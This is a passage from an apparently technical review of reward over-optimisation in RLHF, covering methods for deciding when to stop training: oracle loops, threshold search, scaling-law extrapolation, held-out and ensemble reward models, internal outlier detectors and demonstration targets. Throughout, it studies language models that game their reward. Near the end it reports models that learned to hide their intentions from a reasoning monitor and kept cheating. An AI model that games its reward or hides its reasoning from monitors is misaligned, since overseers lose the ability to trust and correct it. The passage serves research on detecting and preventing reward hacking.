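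The repaired loop may need few calls if the oracle is good. If each call halves the bound, two calls take it from 90° to 22.5°. If the two replies to urgent questions differed by only 0.01, the bound would have to fall below about 0.6°, which takes eight calls. But each call could require a great many human judgements, because the oracle has to provide both a better proxy and a guaranteed limit on the remaining error. New ratings can improve a reward model, but they can't easily supply that limit, as the hundred-action example showed.

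The published procedure also starts with a random proxy and a bound of 90°. About half of all random proxies are more than 90° from the true reward, so this bound is often wrong. The first leg still passes the test because it runs straight along the projected proxy, so the true reward may fall. Developers should therefore call the oracle before the first step. The pseudocode's test also compares the wrong quantities. The pseudocode doesn't recalculate the direction after the oracle returns a new proxy, so it could call the oracle forever. Karwowski and colleagues describe the loop as an initial exploration and report no experiments with it.

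### Moving the caps during one run

Moskovitz and colleagues use occasional checks to find the caps for a composite reward. Their main method needs several complete training runs to locate the turning points before constrained training begins. To avoid these extra runs, they also tried using Nelder–Mead to adjust the caps during a single run. This search method needs only the score at each point, not the slope.

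With two caps, the search keeps three pairs of thresholds, which form a triangle. For each pair, the constrained method trains the model until it reaches the thresholds, and the gold metric then scores the result. Suppose the pairs (intent first, then METEOR) and their gold scores are as follows.

| Intent threshold | METEOR threshold | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
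| 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

The first pair is the worst. The midpoint of the other two is (0.47, 0.19), and reflecting the worst pair through it gives (0.50, 0.20), so the search tries that next. If the new pair beats all three, the search goes twice as far from the midpoint, to (0.53, 0.21). If it does worse than both of the better pairs, the search tries a point between the midpoint and the old worst pair, (0.455, 0.185). If even that is no improvement, it moves the two worse pairs halfway towards the best one. The triangle therefore moves uphill and then shrinks around a peak. (The pseudocode treats lower scores as better, so anyone who copies it should reverse the sign of the gold score.)

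Random starting thresholds were often combinations the model couldn't reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score, so Moskovitz and colleagues started the triangle near the scores of the untrained policy. They also allowed each pair of thresholds at most an eighth of the training steps, then scored the model whether or not it had reached them. If the search returned to within 5% of an earlier pair, it reused that pair's score.

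The search ran for 256,000 steps, twice the usual length, and took about 20 hours on one graphics processor. An ordinary run took 8 to 10 hours. Finding fixed caps took ten runs and using them took another, roughly 90 to 110 hours in total. The search performed well in about a fifth of that time, although one run settled on a lower peak.

This success may be partly luck. Moskovitz and colleagues warn that the range of reachable thresholds was small, so the starting triangle had a moderate chance of already containing a reasonable pair. The time limit also left little room to search. If each pair used its full 32,000 steps, the run would have tested only eight pairs, including the three that formed the starting triangle.

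Human ratings would make the search harder, because every move depends on which pair scored higher. With 400 comparisons per pair and a true difference of 2 percentage points, the search would put two pairs in the wrong order 28% of the time. Reusing old scores is also risky, because the same component scores can go with different true rewards. Moskovitz and colleagues call for tests with larger ranges of reachable thresholds, and suggest Bayesian optimisation as another search method.

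### Predicting the peak from early measurements

If the true reward follows a predictable curve, developers could measure the early part and calculate where the peak will be. Gao and colleagues looked for such a curve using language models from the GPT-3 series. Their gold reward model, which had six billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90% of these pairs to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

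They measured optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. With the reference policy's gold reward set to zero, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

the first for best-of-n sampling and the second for reinforcement learning. In both, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimisation takes over, and each method has its own values.

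At a peak, the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so

$$d^\star=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R^\star=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

(One figure caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the height of the peak, but this is its location.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha-\beta\ln d-\beta$, so

$$d^\star=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R^\star=\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}.$$

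Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$ for best-of-n. The gold reward peaks at 1.25 when $d=2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples. If developers estimate $\beta$ as 0.15 instead, they will aim for $d=3.33$ and draw about 180,000 samples, roughly 130 times as many as they need. The gold reward there is 1.11, only 11% below the peak, because the curve is flat near the top.

An error in $\beta$ matters more for reinforcement learning, because the location of its peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. The next table compares the effects of 25% errors in $\beta$ on both methods, using invented values with $\alpha=1$.

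| Method | True $\beta$ | Estimated $\beta$ | Chosen $d$ | Gold reward | Loss from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.2 | 0.15 | 3.33 | 1.11 | 11% |
| Best-of-n | 0.2 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 0.3 | 10.3 | 0.69 | 62% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 1.63 | 9% |

For both methods, overestimating $\beta$ and stopping early does less harm than underestimating it by the same amount and stopping late. Developers with an uncertain estimate are therefore better off using a value towards the top of the plausible range.

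Two measurements are enough in principle to estimate both coefficients, because dividing the best-of-n curve by $d$ gives a straight line, $\alpha-\beta d$. In the first example, people could rate answers chosen from about 6 samples, where $d=1$ and the reward is 0.80, and from about 25 samples, where $d=1.5$ and the reward is 1.05. Dividing each reward by its $d$ gives 0.80 and 0.70. The line through these two points gives the correct coefficients and places the peak at 1,400 samples.

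The estimate is sensitive to noise. If gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 400 ratings has a standard error of 0.05. If the second measurement comes out one standard error higher, at 1.10 instead of 1.05, the estimated peak moves to $d=3.5$, or more than half a million samples, where the true reward is 16% below its maximum. Developers could limit this risk by drawing somewhat more samples, collecting new ratings and refitting the line before going further.

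### How well do the curves extrapolate?

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, a KL divergence of about 6. They then ran an experiment with up to 60,000 samples, a divergence of about 10, and the formula they had already chosen predicted the results well. The test for reinforcement learning was weaker. They fitted the coefficients to the early part of each run and compared the curve with the rest, but they had chosen the formula after seeing runs of that length.

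The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ for both methods, so over-optimisation set in more slowly. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every size. In the invented example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.35 with $\alpha$ fixed would move the peak from $d=4.5$ to $d=6.4$ and raise its height from 1.79 to 2.24. Developers could in principle measure a few small reward models and predict the peak for a larger one.

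The amount of training data had a less regular effect on the coefficients. More data generally gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one gained less. If policy size has little effect on the location of the peak in general, developers could locate it with a small policy. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit found with one method can't be used for the other.

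The same curve gives a rough estimate of how much fresh feedback helps. Suppose developers collect new preferences and train a new reward model $k$ times, at equal intervals. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the gold reward at a total distance $d$ rises by $\beta d\ln k$ compared with a single round. In the reinforcement learning example, a second round would raise the gold reward at $d=4.48$ from 1.79 to about 3.0. The estimate can't hold for every $k$, because the predicted reward grows without limit as $k$ increases. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail below some minimum distance per round. This procedure doesn't need a guaranteed bound, as the oracle does, but it also provides no guarantee.

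More recently, Aouad and colleagues tested a related prediction, that the peak gold reward under best-of-n grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. They varied that number from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold reward reached with up to 8,192 samples. The predicted formula fitted the results with an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for the plain logarithm and 0.571 for a straight line. The results support strongly diminishing returns from extra data, but they can't distinguish the predicted formula from the plain logarithm. They also concern the height of the peak, while a developer who wants to stop in time needs to know where it occurs.

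*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) relates the highest gold score to the sizes of the policy and of the language model that judges its answers. Both sizes were substantially associated with the score. But the fit used six coefficients for only 16 configurations, and the learned evaluator that supplied the gold scores also selected the checkpoints. The paper sets aside its earlier curves based on KL divergence because some of the distance values could not be fully traced to their origin. It therefore doesn't test whether early measurements predict a later peak.

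The evidence that a fitted curve can predict a peak not yet observed still comes mainly from GPT-3 models with an artificial gold reward. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could actively manipulate the proxy, which they thought their own models could not do. If a model suddenly found a new way to exploit the proxy, it would not show up in the early measurements, so developers who rely on a fitted curve still need to check the true reward near the predicted peak.

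### Using the same ratings for every sample size

Unlike training, best-of-n leaves the reference policy unchanged, so developers can rate one set of its answers and use the ratings to estimate the true reward for many values of $n$. Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune to find the best setting for best-of-n and related sampling methods. It needs the proxy score and the true reward for a sample of answers, and it searches for the setting at which the expected true reward stops rising.

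For best-of-n, the calculation starts by ranking answers by proxy score. Let $u$ be an answer's rank as a fraction, so that 0.9 means it scores higher than 90% of the reference policy's answers. Let $g(u)$ be the average true reward of answers at that rank. The highest of $n$ random ranks has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the expected true reward is

$$T(n)=\int_0^1 g(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

Setting the slope to zero gives the condition for a turning point:

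$$\int_0^1 g(u)\left(\frac1n+\ln u\right)n\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

Increasing $n$ makes answers near the top more likely and all others less likely. At the turning point, the resulting gains and losses in true reward cancel. Under the conditions described earlier, there is at most one turning point, but developers should check that it is a peak and not a trough.

Suppose that $g(u)=u-0.5u^{20}$. Answers with higher proxy scores are better for most of the range, but the very highest-scoring ones exploit the proxy. The expected true reward is then

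$$T(n)=\frac{n}{n+1}-\frac{0.5\,n}{n+20}.$$

It is 0.48 for one sample, 0.73 for five, 0.75 for eight, 0.70 for twenty and 0.57 for a hundred. It peaks at $n=7.8$, so the best whole number of samples is eight. Developers who drew a hundred samples would lose about two-thirds of the improvement that eight samples give over one.

In practice, developers don't know $g$ and have to estimate it from rated answers. They need many answers to calculate the ranks, but the proxy can score these automatically. Getting enough human ratings for answers near the top is harder. If people rate 200 answers picked at random, only about ten will be in the top 5% by proxy score. With eight samples, best-of-n has a 34% chance of picking an answer in the top 5%, but with a hundred samples the chance is more than 99%.

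The 200 ratings are therefore equivalent to about 47 equally weighted ratings for estimating the true reward at $n=8$, and only about four at $n=100$. They can give a reasonable estimate of a peak at $n=8$ but would provide almost no information about one at $n=1000$. Developers considering large values of $n$ should rate more of the highest-scoring answers and correct for the uneven sampling.

Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random rather than fixed number of answers. When proxy scores are uniformly distributed, it comes very close to the policy with the highest proxy reward for a given KL divergence. Its average number of samples can take any value, so HedgeTune can adjust it more finely than a whole number $n$. In their experiments, methods tuned this way did significantly better than ordinary best-of-n with little extra computation. The ratings remain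 valid only while the prompts, the proxy and the reference policy stay the same, so training the model further requires new ratings.

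## Can a turning point be found with no access to the true reward?

Developers would like a signal that shows when to stop without relying on human ratings, which cost money and go out of date when the policy or the proxy changes. The proxy and the training run alone can't provide one, because the same run can be consistent with one true reward under which developers should stop and another under which they should continue.

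The three-reply chatbot is an example. In case A, the true rewards for the long answer, the short answer and a refusal equal the proxy scores of 1, 0.6 and 0. Stopping at the bend then loses 0.15. In case B, the true rewards are 0.9, 1 and 0, and continuing to the end loses 0.0375. The policies, proxy scores and KL divergences are the same at every step in A and B, so a rule that uses only these must stop at the bend in both cases or in neither.

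Developers could compromise by training four-fifths of the way from the bend to the end, which loses 0.03 in either case. But we can only calculate this compromise because we know the two cases. If the true rewards were 1, 0.1 and 0, the same compromise would lose 0.0675. Developers could instead estimate how likely each case is. Stopping at the bend has a lower expected loss than continuing to the end only if case B is more than 80% likely, but the proxy's record doesn't contain that probability.

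The same argument rules out anything else that developers could calculate from the run, such as the point where the training loss levels off, which *EvalStop* used as a baseline. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that for much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. They explained that a small policy change alters the reward in proportion to the change's size, and the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. They hoped such regularities might help to detect unexpected behaviour. A departure from this relationship would show that the policy had moved a long way, but the relationship is identical in cases A and B.

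A useful signal therefore needs information from another source, such as a second reward model, examples of good answers or experience from earlier runs. Using any of these requires an assumption about how it relates to the true reward.

### A reward model kept out of training

Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy on one model's scores and used the other model only for evaluation. The two models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to that model.

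This comparison is hard to turn into a stopping rule. In this invented example, each model's score is the true reward plus an error that both models share and an error specific to that model. Training raises the shared error and the training model's specific error, but the held-out model's specific error stays at zero.

| Step | True reward | Shared error | Training model's own error | Training score | Held-out score |
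|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 300 | 5 | 3.5 | 3 | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| 400 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 | 8 |

Developers could stop when the gap between the two scores exceeds some limit. With a limit of 1, they would stop at step 200, where the true reward peaks. With a limit of 0.4 they would stop at step 100, and with a limit of 2 at step 300. They can't tell from the two scores which limit is right, because the gap measures only the training model's own error. If they instead wait for the held-out score to fall, they will choose step 300, because the shared error hides the decline in true reward. Without a shared error, the held-out score would equal the true reward and they would choose step 200.

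Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are not conclusive because the two models may fail in similar ways. Both halves of the data came from the same pool of crowdworkers, who often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Two reward models trained on such preferences could both reward invented links, and the held-out score would then rise as the policy produced more of them. Bai and colleagues describe a more rigorous test, in which crowdworkers compare copies of the policy saved during training, but this requires new human ratings.

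The held-out model also uses preference data that could have improved the training model. Another option is to use a held-out model that is larger than the training model. Bai and colleagues compared seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were harder to exploit. Policies trained on the smaller ones eventually scored poorly on the largest. A large held-out model can therefore reveal errors that a small training model makes because of its size, but not errors in the human judgements that both models learned from.

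### Disagreement among several reward models

With several reward models, developers can look for answers on which the models disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of five reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores. One takes the mean and another takes the lowest score. The remaining method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

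$$R=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k R_i-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\bigl(R_i-\bar R\bigr)^2,$$

where $k$ is the number of models, $\bar R$ is their mean score and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for disagreement.

Suppose five models give one answer scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and another answer 5, 1, 1.5, 1 and 1.5. Both answers have a mean of 2, but the variances are 0.004 and 2.3, so with $\lambda=0.5$ the combined scores are about 2.0 and 0.85. Ranking by the lowest score, 1.9 against 1, also puts the answer on which the models agree first. If a third answer contains an invented link and all five models give it a 5, it ranks first under every method.

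Coste and colleagues tested the ensembles on a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences for training the reward models and scored the results. In some experiments, they mislabelled a quarter of the preferences to imitate human disagreement. For best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, using the ensemble's lowest score or the variance penalty prevented any visible over-optimisation. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with a single reward model, or about 75% higher when preferences were mislabelled. Using the mean score still led to over-optimisation when preferences were mislabelled, because one model that greatly overrates an answer can raise the mean.

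With reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

These experiments used ensembles to supply the training reward, not to decide when to stop. Developers could stop when the ensemble's lowest score no longer rises, but if they also train on that score, it is a new proxy. To get separate evidence, they have to hold some of the models out of training.

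Whether more models help depends on how their errors arise. Suppose each of five models overrates 20% of answers. If the errors are independent, all five overrate the same answer only 0.032% of the time. A sample of 12,500 answers would still contain about four such answers, so very strong selection could find them. If instead a common cause makes every model overrate the same 5% of answers, a sample of that size contains on average at least 625 answers that every model overrates, and adding more models can't reduce that number.

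The models in each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data, differing only in the order of the data and the random starting values of their final layer. Coste and colleagues chose not to give each model different data because training on less data made the models worse. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* cites a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues subtitled *Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

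### Unusual answers inside a reward model

Developers can examine how a reward model represents an answer internally instead of comparing scores. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* introduces a reward model called InfoRM, which condenses each answer to 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. Training encourages the model to keep only the information that helps predict human preferences. In this condensed form, answers that exploit the reward tend to lie far from the reference policy's answers.

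To measure how far, the paper uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the reference answers normally vary. If $s$ is the list of numbers for an answer, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix for the reference policy's answers, the distance is

$$D=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}.$$

Suppose there are only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer that differs from the average by 1 in only the first number is at a distance of 1, while an answer that differs by 1 in only the second is at a distance of 10, because that difference is ten standard deviations.

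If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a known distribution, so developers can calculate how unusual an answer is. With two numbers, only 1% of the reference policy's answers have a distance above 3.03. The paper counts answers beyond the 1% cut-off as outliers and tracks their share of the trained policy's output. A policy that still behaved like the reference policy would produce about 10 outliers per 1,000 answers. (The paper filters out the most extreme reference answers to make the distribution closer to normal, so the real rate may differ.)

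In experiments with four language models of seven or eight billion parameters, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply in runs with reward hacking. The early-stopping test described above used this rise to decide when to stop training a policy on an ordinary reward model. InfoRM was only a monitor in that test, so the policy had no direct incentive to avoid producing outliers. The paper doesn't state what share triggered the stop, and developers would need to choose that limit for a new run.

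The evidence that outliers are exploitative answers comes from GPT-4, which labelled answers as hacked if they were very repetitive, needlessly cautious or irrelevant. These are common results of over-optimisation, but the criteria don't cover fluent, relevant answers that are wrong, so the experiments give little evidence of whether InfoRM would detect them. GPT-4 also judged whether early stopping had improved the policy, so a mistake it makes consistently, such as trusting a confident tone, could affect both the labels and the final comparison.

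The outlier test is also poorly suited to detecting the overuse of familiar answers, as opposed to strange new ones. If the reference policy gives an answer with probability $p$, that answer's squared Mahalanobis distance is at most $(1-p)/p$. In the three-reply example, the long answer starts with a probability of one third, so its distance is at most 1.41. It can never count as an outlier, even if the policy comes to give it every time and the true reward falls as a result. With 128 numbers, the cut-off for the squared distance is about 168, so no answer that makes up more than 0.6% of the reference policy's output can be an outlier.

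The opposite mistake is also possible. A policy that finds a better way to answer a question may produce something the reference policy never would. The Mahalanobis distance measures only how unusual the answer is, so it cannot distinguish a better answer from a worse one.

### Newer detectors and the pressure on them

In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues describe several other detectors that work during training. Evaluator Stress Tests change the policy's answers in controlled ways and compare the effects on the reward. In an invented example, an answer from a late checkpoint scores 8. Removing its headings and bullet points lowers the score to 5, but making a key fact false lowers it only to 7.8. The score clearly depends more on the formatting than on that fact being true, so further gains may come from formatting alone.

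This kind of test partly avoids the problem of cases A and B, because it uses developers' knowledge that a false statement should be penalised more than a missing heading. They don't need to know the whole true reward. But the test can find only the shortcuts they think to check, and it doesn't determine how much formatting is too much.

Adversarial Reward Auditing trains a separate network to distinguish real quality from exploitation using the reward model's internal representations. Another method monitors the activations in the policy's own final layer. According to Wang and colleagues, a measure of their size drops sharply when the policy begins to ignore the prompt and rely on a template that earns high rewards. This method takes little compute, but it may miss a policy that exploits the reward while still responding closely to the prompt, for example by agreeing with whatever opinion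 the user expresses.

Wang and colleagues warn that detectors used for early stopping or as penalties come under optimisation pressure and can themselves be subject to Goodhart's law. The pressure is most direct when training penalises the policy for triggering the detector. Their survey describes an experiment in which a monitor detected reward hacking in coding tasks by reading a model's written reasoning. Once training took the monitor into account, models learned to hide their intentions in the reasoning and kept cheating.

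A detector that only stops the run puts less pressure on the policy to evade it, because the policy gets no reward for doing so. But developers who repeat training until the detector raises no alarm are selecting for runs that evade it. Suppose a detector misses 5% of harmful runs, and developers try 20 different settings that all lead to harmful runs. If the misses are independent, there is a 64% chance that the detector misses at least one of these runs, which the developers would then keep.

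### Aiming for the score of a good example

Examples of good answers provide another way to limit the proxy. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to match the score of an example answer instead of getting the highest possible score. If $R(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y_d$ is the example, the training reward is

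$$-\bigl(R(x,y)-R(x,y_d)\bigr)^2.$$

Moskovitz and colleagues needed a gold metric to find the turning points for their caps. Here, the target comes from the example, so developers need neither a gold metric nor preliminary training runs.

This method can tell case A from case B if the example's writer knows what people want. In case B, the writer gives the short answer, which has a proxy score of 0.6. The chatbot then loses 0.16 for a long answer, 0.36 for a refusal and nothing for a short answer, so it learns to give the short answer every time. Its true reward is 1, higher than the 0.9375 at the bend. In case A, the writer gives the long answer, so the target is 1 and the chatbot correctly learns to give long answers.

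But an answer can match the score without being as good. If the chatbot could also give a rude short answer with a proxy score of 0.6, the score would not favour the polite one.

Rita and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. The examples were summaries that annotators had clearly preferred to an alternative. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the results between 0 and 1.

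| Summaries | Reward-model score | Average length in tokens | Factuality | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4.14 | 40 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Trained for the highest score | 5.64 | 95 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Trained to match the example's score | 4.17 | 138 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Trained to match the example's score and length | 4.23 | 39 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The model that matched only the score came within 0.03 of the examples' average, but its summaries were more than three times as long. Adding length as a second target fixed this. The fix worked because the experimenters had noticed the problem and could measure it. An unnoticed difference, such as a misleading emphasis, would have remained.

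The summaries are also weak evidence that the method prevents a decline, because the model trained for the highest score did as well on factuality as the models with targets, and Rita and colleagues saw no over-optimisation in it. Their experiment with film reviews is more informative. A model trained to write positive reviews with no KL penalty earned nearly the highest possible reward, but the judge rated its writing as almost completely unnatural. Matching the scores of real reviews avoided this. A carefully tuned KL penalty also worked, but finding the right strength took many training runs.

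The target assumes that the proxy is still reliable at the examples' scores. Bai and colleagues similarly compared their policy's scores with those of answers in their preference data. The policy's harmlessness scores were near the top of the data's range, while its helpfulness scores were well within it. They concluded that training had gone too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness. This fits the behaviour of earlier versions of the model, which had recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The comparison gives each component its own warning level, but a score within the data's range can still come from behaviour unlike that in the data, as happened with the 138-token summaries.

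Examples can also set the target too low. In 2022, Bai and colleagues reported that crowdworkers preferred their model's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, but warned against reading too much into this comparison. If a model can already do better than the people who write the examples, stopping when its score matches theirs may end training long before the proxy becomes unreliable.

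### Budgets from earlier runs

Developers who have seen similar runs go wrong can set a fixed number of training steps. DeepSeek took this kind of precaution with its reasoning model R1, using rewards from preference models only for a short stretch late in training.

Developers can even use past runs to guarantee a limit on the chance of stopping too late. Suppose they have measured when the true reward peaked in nine earlier runs, and the new run comes from the same process. Each of the ten runs is then equally likely to have the earliest peak. If the developers stop the new run at the earliest of the nine known peaks, they have a one-in-ten chance of going past the new run's peak. This holds whatever the shape of the reward curves. With 19 earlier runs, the chance falls to one in twenty, but the earliest known peak is also likely to come sooner, so stopping there loses more improvement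 on average.

The guarantee depends on the new run being similar to the old ones, and small changes can break that similarity. In the rubric experiments by Yang and colleagues, a step budget based on the medical run would have overshot the peak on science questions by about 40 steps. In the legal-reasoning run in *Better Call Reward*, accuracy was already falling after step 15.

The same number of steps can also represent different amounts of optimisation. Coste and colleagues trained policies for 3,000 steps with their smaller reward models but 6,000 with the largest, because the policy changed more slowly with the largest model. Bai and colleagues' two reward models began to disagree at 150,000 samples, but that would be a poor budget for a developer with a smaller reward model, since smaller models were easier to exploit. A budget set in KL divergence corrects for the speed of training,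 but not for differences in proxy quality.

### Checking the signal instead of the run

None of these methods measures the true reward during the run it is meant to stop, but checking that the method works still requires the true reward or a substitute for it. Coste and colleagues used a gold model for this check, the InfoRM experiments used GPT-4, and Rita and colleagues used Llama. A budget based on past runs requires measurements of the true reward in those runs.

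Experimenters often use the same measurements to choose settings, as in the *Correlated Proxies* experiments. For their main comparison with reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues also chose the KL penalty that gave each method the best final gold score.

Measuring the true reward only in early runs can still save a great deal of money. A company training a hundred similar models could pay for careful human ratings in the first twenty and rely on a cheaper signal for the rest. But even if using the signal would have stopped all twenty runs in time, the company could say with 95% confidence only that the signal's failure rate was below about 14%. To lower that bound to 5%, it would need 59 runs without a failure. The calculation also assumes that later runs resemble the tested ones.
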